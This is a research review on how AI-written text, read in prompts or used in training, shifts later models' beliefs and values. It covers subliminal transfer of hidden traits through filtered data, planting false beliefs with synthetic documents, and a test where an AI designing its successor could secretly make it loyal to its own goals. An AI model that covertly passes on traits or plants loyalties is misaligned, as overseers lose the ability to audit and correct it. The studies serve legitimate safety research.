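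Ghosh and colleagues compared the biases of the two modes by measuring how improbable the same test strings were for a model that had read the examples in its prompt and for one that had trained on them. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Even a correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variation in one set unexplained by the other. The researchers conclude that the biases are similar while the model has only partly learned the language and diverge as it becomes proficient.

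The early similarity is weaker support for the premise than it seems. Before any examples, the model that will read them and the model that will be trained on them are identical, so their correlation would be 1. After a few examples, they may still agree mainly because neither has changed much. A better test of whether reading and training change a model in the same way would be to correlate the changes in each string's probability since the start. The same check would be needed if a model that had read a text and a model trained on it agreed on most moral questions.

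### Reading a claim and coming to believe it

Studies of false beliefs are closer to moral text, because they test whether a model accepts what it reads. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared persuasive prompts with fine-tuning on model-written documents that treated a false claim as true. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Llama 3.3 70B used such claims in related tasks under either method. For example, it would use the higher temperature when writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

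When the researchers told the model to examine its beliefs critically, or had another model argue against the claim, the prompted model often gave the claim up. The fine-tuned model usually defended it, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The two methods would have looked alike if the researchers had only tested whether the model could apply the claim.

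Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. When they decoded the model's middle layers, they also found words such as "false" and "wrong". A model fine-tuned on documents about the fact stated it as its own knowledge, and its decoded layers showed little sign that the fact was false.

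Sutradhar and Roger narrowed the gap by fine-tuning the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. They then put new false facts in the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The model still abandoned the new fact more easily when challenged than a model trained on that fact. How closely reading resembles training therefore depends partly on how a model has learned to treat its prompt, so it may differ between models.

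The sharpest contrast between the two comes from documents that reject a claim. For *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues wrote articles about fabricated claims, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, with repeated warnings that the claims were false. Models given these articles in the prompt identified the claims as false. But Qwen3.5 answered as if the claims were true 2.5% of the time on average before it was fine-tuned on the articles, and 88.6% afterwards. Fine-tuning on articles without warnings raised the rate to 92.4%, according to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, an Ars Technica report on the study.

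Moral writing often sets out a view in order to reject it. A model could summarise such an essay correctly when it is in the prompt, yet learn the rejected view when trained on it. The finding also affects how much the loss of hedges in transmission chains matters. If repeated warnings that a claim is false have little effect in training, a "usually" or a "some philosophers think" may also have little effect. Removing those words would then change what a reader understands much more than what a trained model learns. This extrapolates from a finding about invented facts, and a mild qualification may not have the same effect as an outright denial.

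### One passage, many passages and competing evidence

Some of these differences come from how the model receives the text. A model in a chain reads one passage, whereas Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 documents to implant one false fact. Training on a single moral essay would probably do very little, but the same essay can dominate an answer when it is in the prompt. A fair comparison would have to establish how many training passages have the same effect as one prompt, and that number may vary by topic.

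The passage in a chain also has no competing text in the prompt, although the model's earlier training still influences how the model reads it. A training corpus contains other texts on the same subject, some of which disagree, and even a few of these can have a large effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

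In a chain, the model receives an instruction for handling the text, such as to rephrase it, which makes it less likely to treat the text as advice. Training on plain documents includes no such instruction, so the model learns to predict the words without being told whether to treat them as evidence, a style to copy or an opinion to report. Adding a question and answer to each document would train the model directly on what to do with the content.

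A change in the weights outlasts the conversation, unlike the effect of a prompt, but it needn't be permanent. Later training can reverse how a model acts without removing what it learned earlier. In the charter experiment, a small amount of later training led the model to choose profit, but in ordinary conversation it still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

### Moral and political views

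Suppose the strict essay argues that people must keep their promises even when this seriously harms others. A model that reads it can probably summarise the argument fairly. The researcher then describes a new dilemma in which a woman has promised to return a friend's car by noon, but a neighbour needs her to drive him to hospital. If the researcher asks what the essay's author would say, the model should answer that she must return the car. But the same model may tell her to drive to the hospital when asked what she should do, even with the essay still in its prompt.

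A model trained on thousands of such essays might tell her to return the car without mentioning any essay. It might also write excellent essays for the strict view and still tell her to go to the hospital. The charter experiment makes the second outcome plausible, because it separated a model's statements about its rules from its choices. A fair summary therefore shows that the model has understood the essay, but it doesn't show how reading the essay or training on it will affect the model's verdict.

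Reading a text can change the opinions a model states. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), six models answered 51 survey questions before and after reading long political texts. The share of stated positions that changed ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. In a separate experiment, models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with each other for ten rounds, and GPT-5 shifted its stated positions in 54.7% of cases and its choices of action in 40.6%. The reading experiment is closer to a transmission chain because the debates involved deliberate persuasion, but the models that read the texts were not asked to rewrite them.

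Training can also change opinions, though not always in the direction a reader of the text would expect. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to prefer coastal or southern American sports teams changed their political answers. However, the coastal and southern models ended up with similar views, not the views common in those regions. One possible explanation is that the training mainly taught the models to state opinions instead of declining to. A reader would have found no politics in the training examples, and training can also pass on traits that readers can't detect in the text.

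*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) comes closest to studying prompting and fine-tuning together. Each changed models' scores on political questionnaires, and the effect of one depended on the other. But the prompts and the fine-tuning data were different texts, so the study can't show whether a text has the same effect in the prompt as in training. No published experiment seems to have given a model the same moral essays in the prompt and in training and then compared its verdicts on new dilemmas.

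Developers sometimes combine reading and training through context distillation. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers had a model answer questions with a constitution in its prompt, kept the answers that followed the constitution, and trained the model on them without the added instructions. As in a chain, a model wrote the text in response to what it had read, and the text included the verdicts. For this kind of training, the chain's value as evidence depends less on whether reading resembles training than on whether the chain produces the sort of answers the developer will train on.

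## Traits passed on by training that readers cannot see in the text

A model trained on another model's text can pick up traits that the text does not express. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and they call the model that writes the text the teacher and the model trained on it the student. For example, a teacher might rewrite a passage about promises so faithfully that neither a human reader nor an AI judge finds any change in meaning. A transmission chain scored by meaning would show no drift, but a student trained on thousands of such rewrites may still acquire one of the teacher's preferences.

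Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025 with sequences of numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that a teacher model told to love owls wrote the numbers, and a student model trained on them then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Teachers that behaved badly in general also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's models but much less consistent in openly available ones.

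### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could carry a trait too. Their teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, instructed to love a particular animal. It paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes, 15 or 16 times each. Another model scored every paraphrase for fidelity, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. They also discarded any containing words linked to the animal, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "fins". Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the animal instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

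For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases by a neutral teacher, which had no favourite animal in its prompt. They also repeated the experiment with sentences that disparaged the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how often each student named the animal as its favourite.

| Animal | Sentences | Student of the neutral teacher | Student of the animal-loving teacher |
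|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Dolphin | Disparaging | 34.4% | 52.5% |
| Eagle | Unrelated | 18.9% | 30.1% |
| Eagle | Disparaging | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Owl | Unrelated | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| Elephant | Unrelated | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| Wolf | Unrelated | 3.4% | 5.5% |

The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and its preference for eagles by 11. The increases were about as large when the student trained on insults to the animal. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults hardly changed the student's preference, so frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain the increases.

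The paper's confidence intervals reflect differences between questions, not between training runs, and each condition seems to rest on a single run. The two neutral students for eagles differ by more than five points, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary for other reasons. The effects for dolphins and eagles are well above that difference and appeared with two separate sets of sentences, but the effects for owls, elephants and wolves are not well above it.

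A second AI judge rejected only 1 to 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. Among these rejects, the researchers found nine in which an animal-loving teacher had softened or reversed an insult, such as by changing "brutal predators" to "fierce hunters". No people rated the paraphrases that both judges accepted, so these may still have differed slightly in tone, and someone reading them one at a time would have had no reason to suspect it. There is a hint of such a difference in the word counts. "Countless" appeared 24 times in the eagle-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, while "adventures", "harmony" and "enjoy" appeared only in the eagle-loving teacher's. However, some words will differ this much by chance in any two large sets of text, and the researchers ran no statistical test.

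### A direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that steering vectors explain this transfer. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its activations. They found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector. When they removed the vector while the teacher was writing number sequences, students hardly acquired the preference, even though the instruction was still in the teacher's prompt. Students did acquire it when they added the vector without the instruction.

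The vector makes the teacher mention cats more, but it also changes the text in arbitrary ways, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the arbitrary changes. A student that shares the teacher's weights can predict these changes better by learning the same vector, which also gives it the teacher's love of cats. In a different model, the vector for cats would have different side effects, so learning it would help less in predicting the teacher's text. Blank and colleagues found that the explanation also held for paraphrases.

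They report that a trait doesn't transfer if its vector doesn't change an untrained model's preferences. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, these traits included preferences for frogs and rabbits. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later transferred both preferences in the same model by tuning the training better. The vector therefore seems to explain much of the effect, but it doesn't reliably predict which traits will fail to transfer.

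### Adapters, prompts and the amount of data

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of one training method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, whereas LoRA trains only an adapter, which it adds to the frozen original weights:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

W₀ is a table of original weights, α sets the size of the change, and B and A are two narrow tables that training adjusts. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the adapter's rank. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

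Each student trained on 10,000 number sequences. In Qwen and Gemma, trait transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at middle ranks and weak again at high ranks. The cat trait transferred best to Qwen at rank 8 and the owl trait at rank 64. Transfer vanished under full fine-tuning, and Llama showed almost none at any rank.

How often the trait appeared also depended on the prompt. Qwen normally receives a short opening instruction stating that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. After training with that instruction at rank 8, it named cats 39% of the time when tested with the same instruction, 2.6% with no opening instruction, and 1.0% with one stating that it was ChatGPT. An audit that used a different prompt from the one in training could therefore miss a trait that the model had acquired.

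Feng and colleagues have since overturned the conclusion about rank. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, at every rank, and it was too low for the smallest adapters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. On about 26,000 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, students named cats 87% of the time after training at rank 1 and 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 sequences, however, the preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect.

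LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary for it. The failure of full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples therefore no longer suggests that general training, which adjusts all the weights on a vast number of different texts, is safe. The finding about prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues used Qwen's default instruction in both training and testing.

The paraphrase experiment is harder to interpret because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models. With 10,000 number sequences, only models trained with low-rank adapters picked up the preference strongly, so the paraphrase result would be easiest to explain if the service used an adapter too. Gisler and colleagues also kept the context fixed, so we don't know whether the love of dolphins would have persisted under a different prompt.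 Their result is good evidence that faithful paraphrases can carry a preference, but it tells us little about how often this happens under other training methods.

### Students from other model families

In most of these experiments, the student starts as a copy of the teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied how much the two models had in common, using number sequences and small base models. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

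When teacher and student came from the same base model, Pythia-160M or a variant of it, 97% of students passed this test, with a typical gain of 35 points. When the two models had the same design but different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, a different family, 14% passed, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. The effect therefore did occur between unrelated models, but it was usually very small. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap using a million sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

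Traits can pass between model families more easily through prose. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to pass on favourable views of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan and Stalin. They had teacher models answer ordinary requests, then filtered out references to the subject. These tests come closest to moral values, though a favourable view of Catholicism is still very different from a position on promises.

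The filtered answers seem to have kept faint hints of Catholicism. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and about 1 in 200 of the filtered answers contained at least one. When a newer AI judge checked a sample, it rejected about half of the answers with such words and 2% of the others. Students trained on answers filtered by this judge named Catholicism about half as often, or less. Transfer between model families may therefore depend partly on cues that a better judge can find, unlike the arbitrary traces that pass between copies of the same model.

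Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for such cues across whole datasets. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences. Then they looked up the 20 terms closest to the average. These included a term related to the hidden subject in 97% of cases when the unbiased model was a version of the teacher, and in 57% when it was a different model. For Catholicism, the closest terms included "compassion", "dignity" and "morals" for GPT-4.1's answers, and "should" and "must" for Qwen's.

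An experimenter could apply the same method to a chain by comparing the average of thousands of rewrites with the average from a neutral model, instead of scoring each passage separately. This would reveal a hidden subject but not the model's attitude to it. Jürß and Liò warn that a dataset of arguments against something may look much like a dataset of arguments for it.

### A hidden moral trait

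Suppose a model is instructed to hold that promises always bind, and it faithfully paraphrases 10,000 passages arguing that promises can sometimes be broken. A copy of the model trained on those paraphrases might become stricter about promises, as the student trained on insults became fonder of dolphins. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Moral views may transfer less easily than a favourite animal if, as Feng and colleagues suspect, simple traits are the easiest to pass on with small adapters.

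But more complex traits can transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer ordinary requests, and found that a copy trained on the answers also got better at counting letters. When Feng and colleagues repeated this with a smaller model, full fine-tuning passed on about half as much of the skill as adapters did.

A test for one moral view might also miss a change in a related one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed a student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers about its favourite colour, animal or city. In 75% of cases, some other answer gained proportionally more than the teacher's own favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". If moral views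 behave similarly, a teacher's strictness about promises might make the student stricter about lying, so an experimenter would need to test a range of related views.

In all these experiments, the teacher had a trait that the student lacked. An ordinary transmission chain has no hidden instruction, and the same model may write the text and later train on it. The neutral teacher in the paraphrase experiment is closer to that situation, and training on its paraphrases changed preferences for the five animals by at most about five points. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes the writing model or gives it a special instruction or persona, and then trains a copy of the original model on its text. A constitution in the writer's prompt is one such instruction, although the developer wants its values to transfer.

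General training on web text is different because the web mixes human writing with the output of many unrelated models, whose prompts give them different traits. Feng and colleagues found that mixing clean answers into a biased dataset weakened the transfer. No experiment has yet shown a hidden preference reaching a new model through a mixture like the web. The best-supported case is the narrower one in which training on a chain's text changes a copy of the model that wrote it, even though the chain preserved the meaning of every passage.

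## How AI-written moral text in a corpus affects a trained model's values

A moral essay written by an AI can affect a new assistant's answers only if someone publishes it, a developer collects it and keeps it in the training data, the model learns something from it during pretraining, and post-training preserves what the model learned. Researchers have studied each of these stages, but no one seems to have followed the same moral text through all of them.

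### How much of the web AI has written

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use to train models. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

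| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central | 27.5% |

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), which covers English pages from the same archive, gives a much lower figure. It found strong signs of AI authorship on about 10% of pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Both teams used the Open Pangram detector, but Visokay and colleagues counted any page that AI had written or revised, added a second detector for English pages, and corrected for detection errors, including missed AI text. These choices probably explain much of the gap.

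New pages contain far more AI text than old ones. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. Pew says these make up 10 to 15% of the total and does not consider them a random subset.

Visokay and colleagues sorted pages by language, type of site and position in the web's network of links, but not by subject, so the AI-written share of moral text is unknown. It could well be below a quarter, because most of the growth in AI-written text came from sites with few links, such as those of small businesses, which contain few moral arguments. Universities publish a good deal of moral philosophy, and their pages are among the least affected. But personal blogs and advice pages also have few links, so their moral text could raise the share.

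### What developers keep

AI-written text can make up a larger or smaller share of a training set than of the web, because developers remove duplicates and poor pages and may give some sources extra weight. Suppose AI wrote a quarter of the pages in an archive, and a filter keeps 40% of the human pages. If the filter keeps 20% of the AI pages, their share falls to 14%. If it favors fluent, tidy prose and keeps 60% of them, their share rises to 33%.

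The effect of AI text on the mixture also depends on how it differs from human text. In the earlier promise example, 20% of the human passages mentioned the minority position, against 15% of the model-written ones. In a corpus that is 24% model-written, 18.8% of passages would mention it (0.76 × 20 + 0.24 × 15). One round of mixing at today's level would hardly matter. The concern is many rounds of mixing, or a subject on which AI text differs much more from human text.

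### Twenty generations of mixed posts

Kovač and colleagues repeatedly mixed human and model-written text in runs of 20 generations. They first fine-tuned a base model on 8,000 human texts, then had it write posts for a shared pool. In each later generation, they trained a fresh model on 4,000 posts drawn from the pool and added 4,000 new ones, some written by that model and the rest by people. The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters.

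Kovač and colleagues varied the synthetic share of the new posts. When they started from human tweets, quality and diversity of meaning hardly changed at a share of 1/16 (250 of every 4,000 posts). The losses grew at 1/8 and again at 1/4, then levelled off at about 1/2.

These thresholds don't transfer directly to the web. An AI-written share of a quarter of all pages, or a third of recent ones, would fall in the range where the tweets deteriorated, but other datasets behaved differently. One collection of Reddit posts also lost quality and diversity, while another lost little of either. Wikipedia paragraphs deteriorated most at intermediate shares of AI text, perhaps because of how the models' biases interacted with the human text.

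To find out why datasets differ, Kovač and colleagues split four of them into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran the process twice on each. Clusters that were well written or covered a wide range of meanings tended to keep their quality better, while those with a varied vocabulary tended to lose more. Moral writing that contains many positions might therefore hold up better than writing that expresses a single position in many different words. This is a guess from correlations, and none of the measures captured moral disagreement.

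They then mixed tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs in the same training set and asked the models to write all three. They tested whether six properties of each domain's human text predicted losses in quality and diversity in that domain and the others. Of 21 statistically significant predictors, only 3 linked a property of one domain's text to a loss in another.

Even the three significant links between domains may be due to chance. The design allows 108 possible links, 72 of them between domains, and a 5% significance threshold would produce three or four false positives among those 72. Within domains, 18 of 36 links were significant. The result suggests that Reddit text may decline while encyclopedic writing holds steady, even if one model learns from both.

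This is only partly reassuring for moral text. All three domains received equal amounts of synthetic text, so the experiment didn't test whether filling one domain with AI text affects another. The models were also told what kind of text to write, which helped them keep the domains apart. A person who asks an assistant about a broken promise doesn't give a similar instruction, such as to draw on philosophy journals rather than advice blogs.

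### Three political outcomes from one pull

Kovač and colleagues ran a test closer to values, using tweets by United States senators. A larger model rated each tweet's political lean, and the researchers built five starting sets, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. Over the generations, the average lean drifted towards neutral, mainly because neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. The shares of moderately left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same.

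The direction of the change depended on the human data. A strong lean to either side became weaker, a moderate lean to the left became stronger, and a moderate lean to the right became a lean to the left. Kovač and colleagues describe these as three regimes, but a single attractor slightly to the left of neutral would produce all of them. In the invented example below, negative numbers are left-wing, the attractor is at −0.3, and every text moves halfway toward it.

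| Start | End | Effect on the lean |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +0.25 | Weaker |
| +0.2 | −0.05 | Reversed |
| −0.1 | −0.20 | Stronger |
| −0.8 | −0.55 | Weaker |

On this reading, whether recursive training "amplifies bias" depends on which side of the attractor the human data start and where the rating scale puts zero. A model did the rating here, so if it places neutral slightly too far to the right, what looks like amplification may be a move towards the real centre. An experiment that tracked moral views would have the same problem, and there is even less agreement about where neutral lies on moral questions.

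### Documents about AI conduct in general training

Kovač and colleagues only fine-tuned existing models, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's training data consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and acted well. Another model was trained on documents in which the AIs acted badly.

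In the test, each model was told that it was an AI assistant and given two options. In one scenario, it was designing its own successor and could make the successor loyal either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Documents about good conduct cut this to 9%, while documents about bad conduct raised it to 51%. Removing most discussion of AI from the ordinary data lowered the rate to 31%.

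Tice and colleagues had also used the test scenarios as seeds for the synthetic documents, with nearly 3,000 for each scenario, so they held back a second set of questions. On these, the good documents still lowered the rate, from 40% to 6%, but the bad ones had no effect. Random choice would score 50%, so even on the first set the bad documents moved the model only from slightly better than chance to about chance.

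The models then went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations followed by preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about good conduct still chose badly less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time against 34%. The model trained on documents about bad conduct also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. In some runs where the documents about bad conduct came late in training, they had a lasting effect.

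A corpus can affect an assistant's conduct after post-training, but not always in the direction the text favors. Good documents added only in the last billion tokens of general training did almost as well as documents spread throughout, with final rates of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively.

The synthetic documents that made up 1% of the corpus all had the same message about one subject and closely matched the test, while most AI text on the web is about other things and has no common message. Their effect therefore doesn't imply that the AI-written quarter of the web has a far larger one. Each condition was also a single training run, on models far smaller than current ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

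### Compassion that fades

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach a model a specific moral value, concern for animals. They had a Gemini model write roughly 2,500 documents, styled as institutional reports, that linked AI assistants with this concern. The documents presented attention to animal welfare as something competent institutions do, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers prepared a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an AI gave compassionate replies.

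They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on each set, then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. A judge model scored the models' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

| Stage | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before ordinary fine-tuning | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

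Most of the effect did not survive later fine-tuning, although the paper lists its survival among its contributions. The first 2,500 ordinary examples removed 29 points, and after 5,000 the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

The table can't show whether any compassion remained at the end, because both models had received compassionate training and both scores rose during the last stage. Part of that rise may come from better question-answering, since ordinary fine-tuning also raised an untreated base model's score, from 10% to between 17% and 20%. A weaker effect may have lasted, since after ordinary fine-tuning, a model trained on the animal documents still showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density.

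Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains why the effects of their documents faded while those of Tice and colleagues' documents lasted. They trained a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started with base models. But they also used only a few million tokens, compared with more than five billion for Tice and colleagues. Either difference could explain the result, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

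Documents that tied compassion to the identity of AI assistants had a larger effect than documents only about animal welfare. If this holds generally, a published conversation in which an assistant gives moral advice might influence later assistants more than an essay with the same advice.

The model that wrote the documents seemed to matter as well. With identical templates, training on Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. But the judge was the same version of Gemini that wrote the Gemini documents, so it may have scored answers in its own style higher. There was also only one training run for each writer.

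### The stage that sets a model's opinions

The example answers used in post-training may affect a model's values more than anything in the web corpus. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested four Llama and Qwen models at many points during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, on 11 subjects and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

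Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models' stances quickly. Fine-tuning on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of that increase came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, instead raised the same model's share of supportive answers by 15 points.

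The models took on the tendencies of their training answers. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive. Models wrote the answers in both datasets, and the people who compiled the datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. This is direct evidence that AI-written text can pass on stances that nobody chose.

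Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on preferences, using two standard datasets and three common methods. They conclude that this caused little or no further change, but some of their figures show larger changes. On climate change, one method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points and another by 20, more than training on Alpaca had shifted the smallest Llama's answers on immigration, though most shifts were smaller.

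Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in style. To test this, they built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when they were opposed. The method that penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, which had produced the 20-point rise on climate change, changed almost nothing here. Preference training can therefore change values, but how much depends on the method and on how clearly the paired answers disagree.

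If AI text on the web made a base model slightly less likely to mention the minority view of promises, training it on a few thousand example answers that mention the view could easily outweigh that effect. A model trained on an all-human corpus could show the same drop after training on a few thousand answers that ignore the view. Bhatia and colleagues did not study general training, so their results don't show how much of a base model's leaning remains on subjects the example answers never cover. One would expect the web corpus to matter most on those subjects.

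### Comparing released models

Comparing successive editions of commercial models can show that their values changed, but not that AI-written text was the cause. Between two editions, a developer may also change the filtering, the example answers, the preference data, the written rules for the model and its size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites one such comparison, a 2026 study by Naser that traced changes in moral values across editions of 14 models.

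Measurement adds further problems. Companies update models without changing the models' names. Models can also give different answers to the same question. Kaplan cites a study in which single versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, respectively. The judge model makes mistakes as well.

Reasoning before answering can also hide a change in a model's values. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they stayed about the same until 90% of the advice was harmful. Comparing an edition that reasons with one that doesn't could therefore show a change in values that training didn't cause, or miss one that it did.

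Comparing many models at a single point in time has similar limits. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Do LLMs Have Values?*, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly, and most were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how developers align models. Models might also be alike because they trained on one another's output or on the same web pages. A survey of finished models can't distinguish these causes. Tice and colleagues could isolate the effect of their documents only because they trained otherwise matching models with and without those documents.

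### What people choose to publish

In the experiments by Kovač and colleagues, everything a model wrote for the pool stayed there. On the web, people ask for a text, reject some versions, edit others and publish what they like. Their choices can outweigh the model's tendency. If 15% of a model's passages about promises mention the minority position, and people are twice as likely to publish those passages as the others, the published share is 26%, above the 20% in the human originals. If people are half as likely, it is 8%.

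Selection also explains why AI-written moral text on the web may not resemble the output of a chain. A blogger who wants a forceful argument will discard a balanced one, while a company's legal department using the same model may do the opposite. Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that people might refuse to use a model that writes badly, which would limit the damage in a real loop. But people can only reject text for faults they notice, and a reader who has never heard of the minority position won't notice that it's missing.

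People may also adopt a model's way of seeing a question and then repeat it in their own words. Such text counts as human in every estimate of the AI-written share, so keeping "human" data in the mixture would no longer protect against the model's influence.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a feedback loop between people and AI could fix a population's beliefs in place. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person collects independent evidence at every step. The AI learns from everyone's stated beliefs, and everyone learns from the AI. People treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so they count the same evidence twice.

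The outcome depends on one number:

gain = (number of people) × (AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI)

Each round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies confidence by a factor called the gain. If there are 100 people, the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of 0.2, and each person gives the AI's a weight of 0.1, the gain is 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2. Existing confidence then doubles every round trip, while a person's own evidence grows only by a fixed amount per step. Early errors outweigh whatever people learn later, and the group becomes certain of something false. If the AI instead gives each person a weight of 0.05, the gain is 0.5, so old errors fade and the group finds the truth.

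Taken literally, the formula implies that lock-in is almost certain for any popular chatbot, because a million users would push the gain above 1 even if trust were tiny. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each member usually falls as a group grows. If the AI gives its users a fixed total weight, the number of users no longer affects the gain, which then depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. The model also assumes that there is a true answer, which is debatable for moral questions, though double counting could produce unjustified certainty whether or not one exists.

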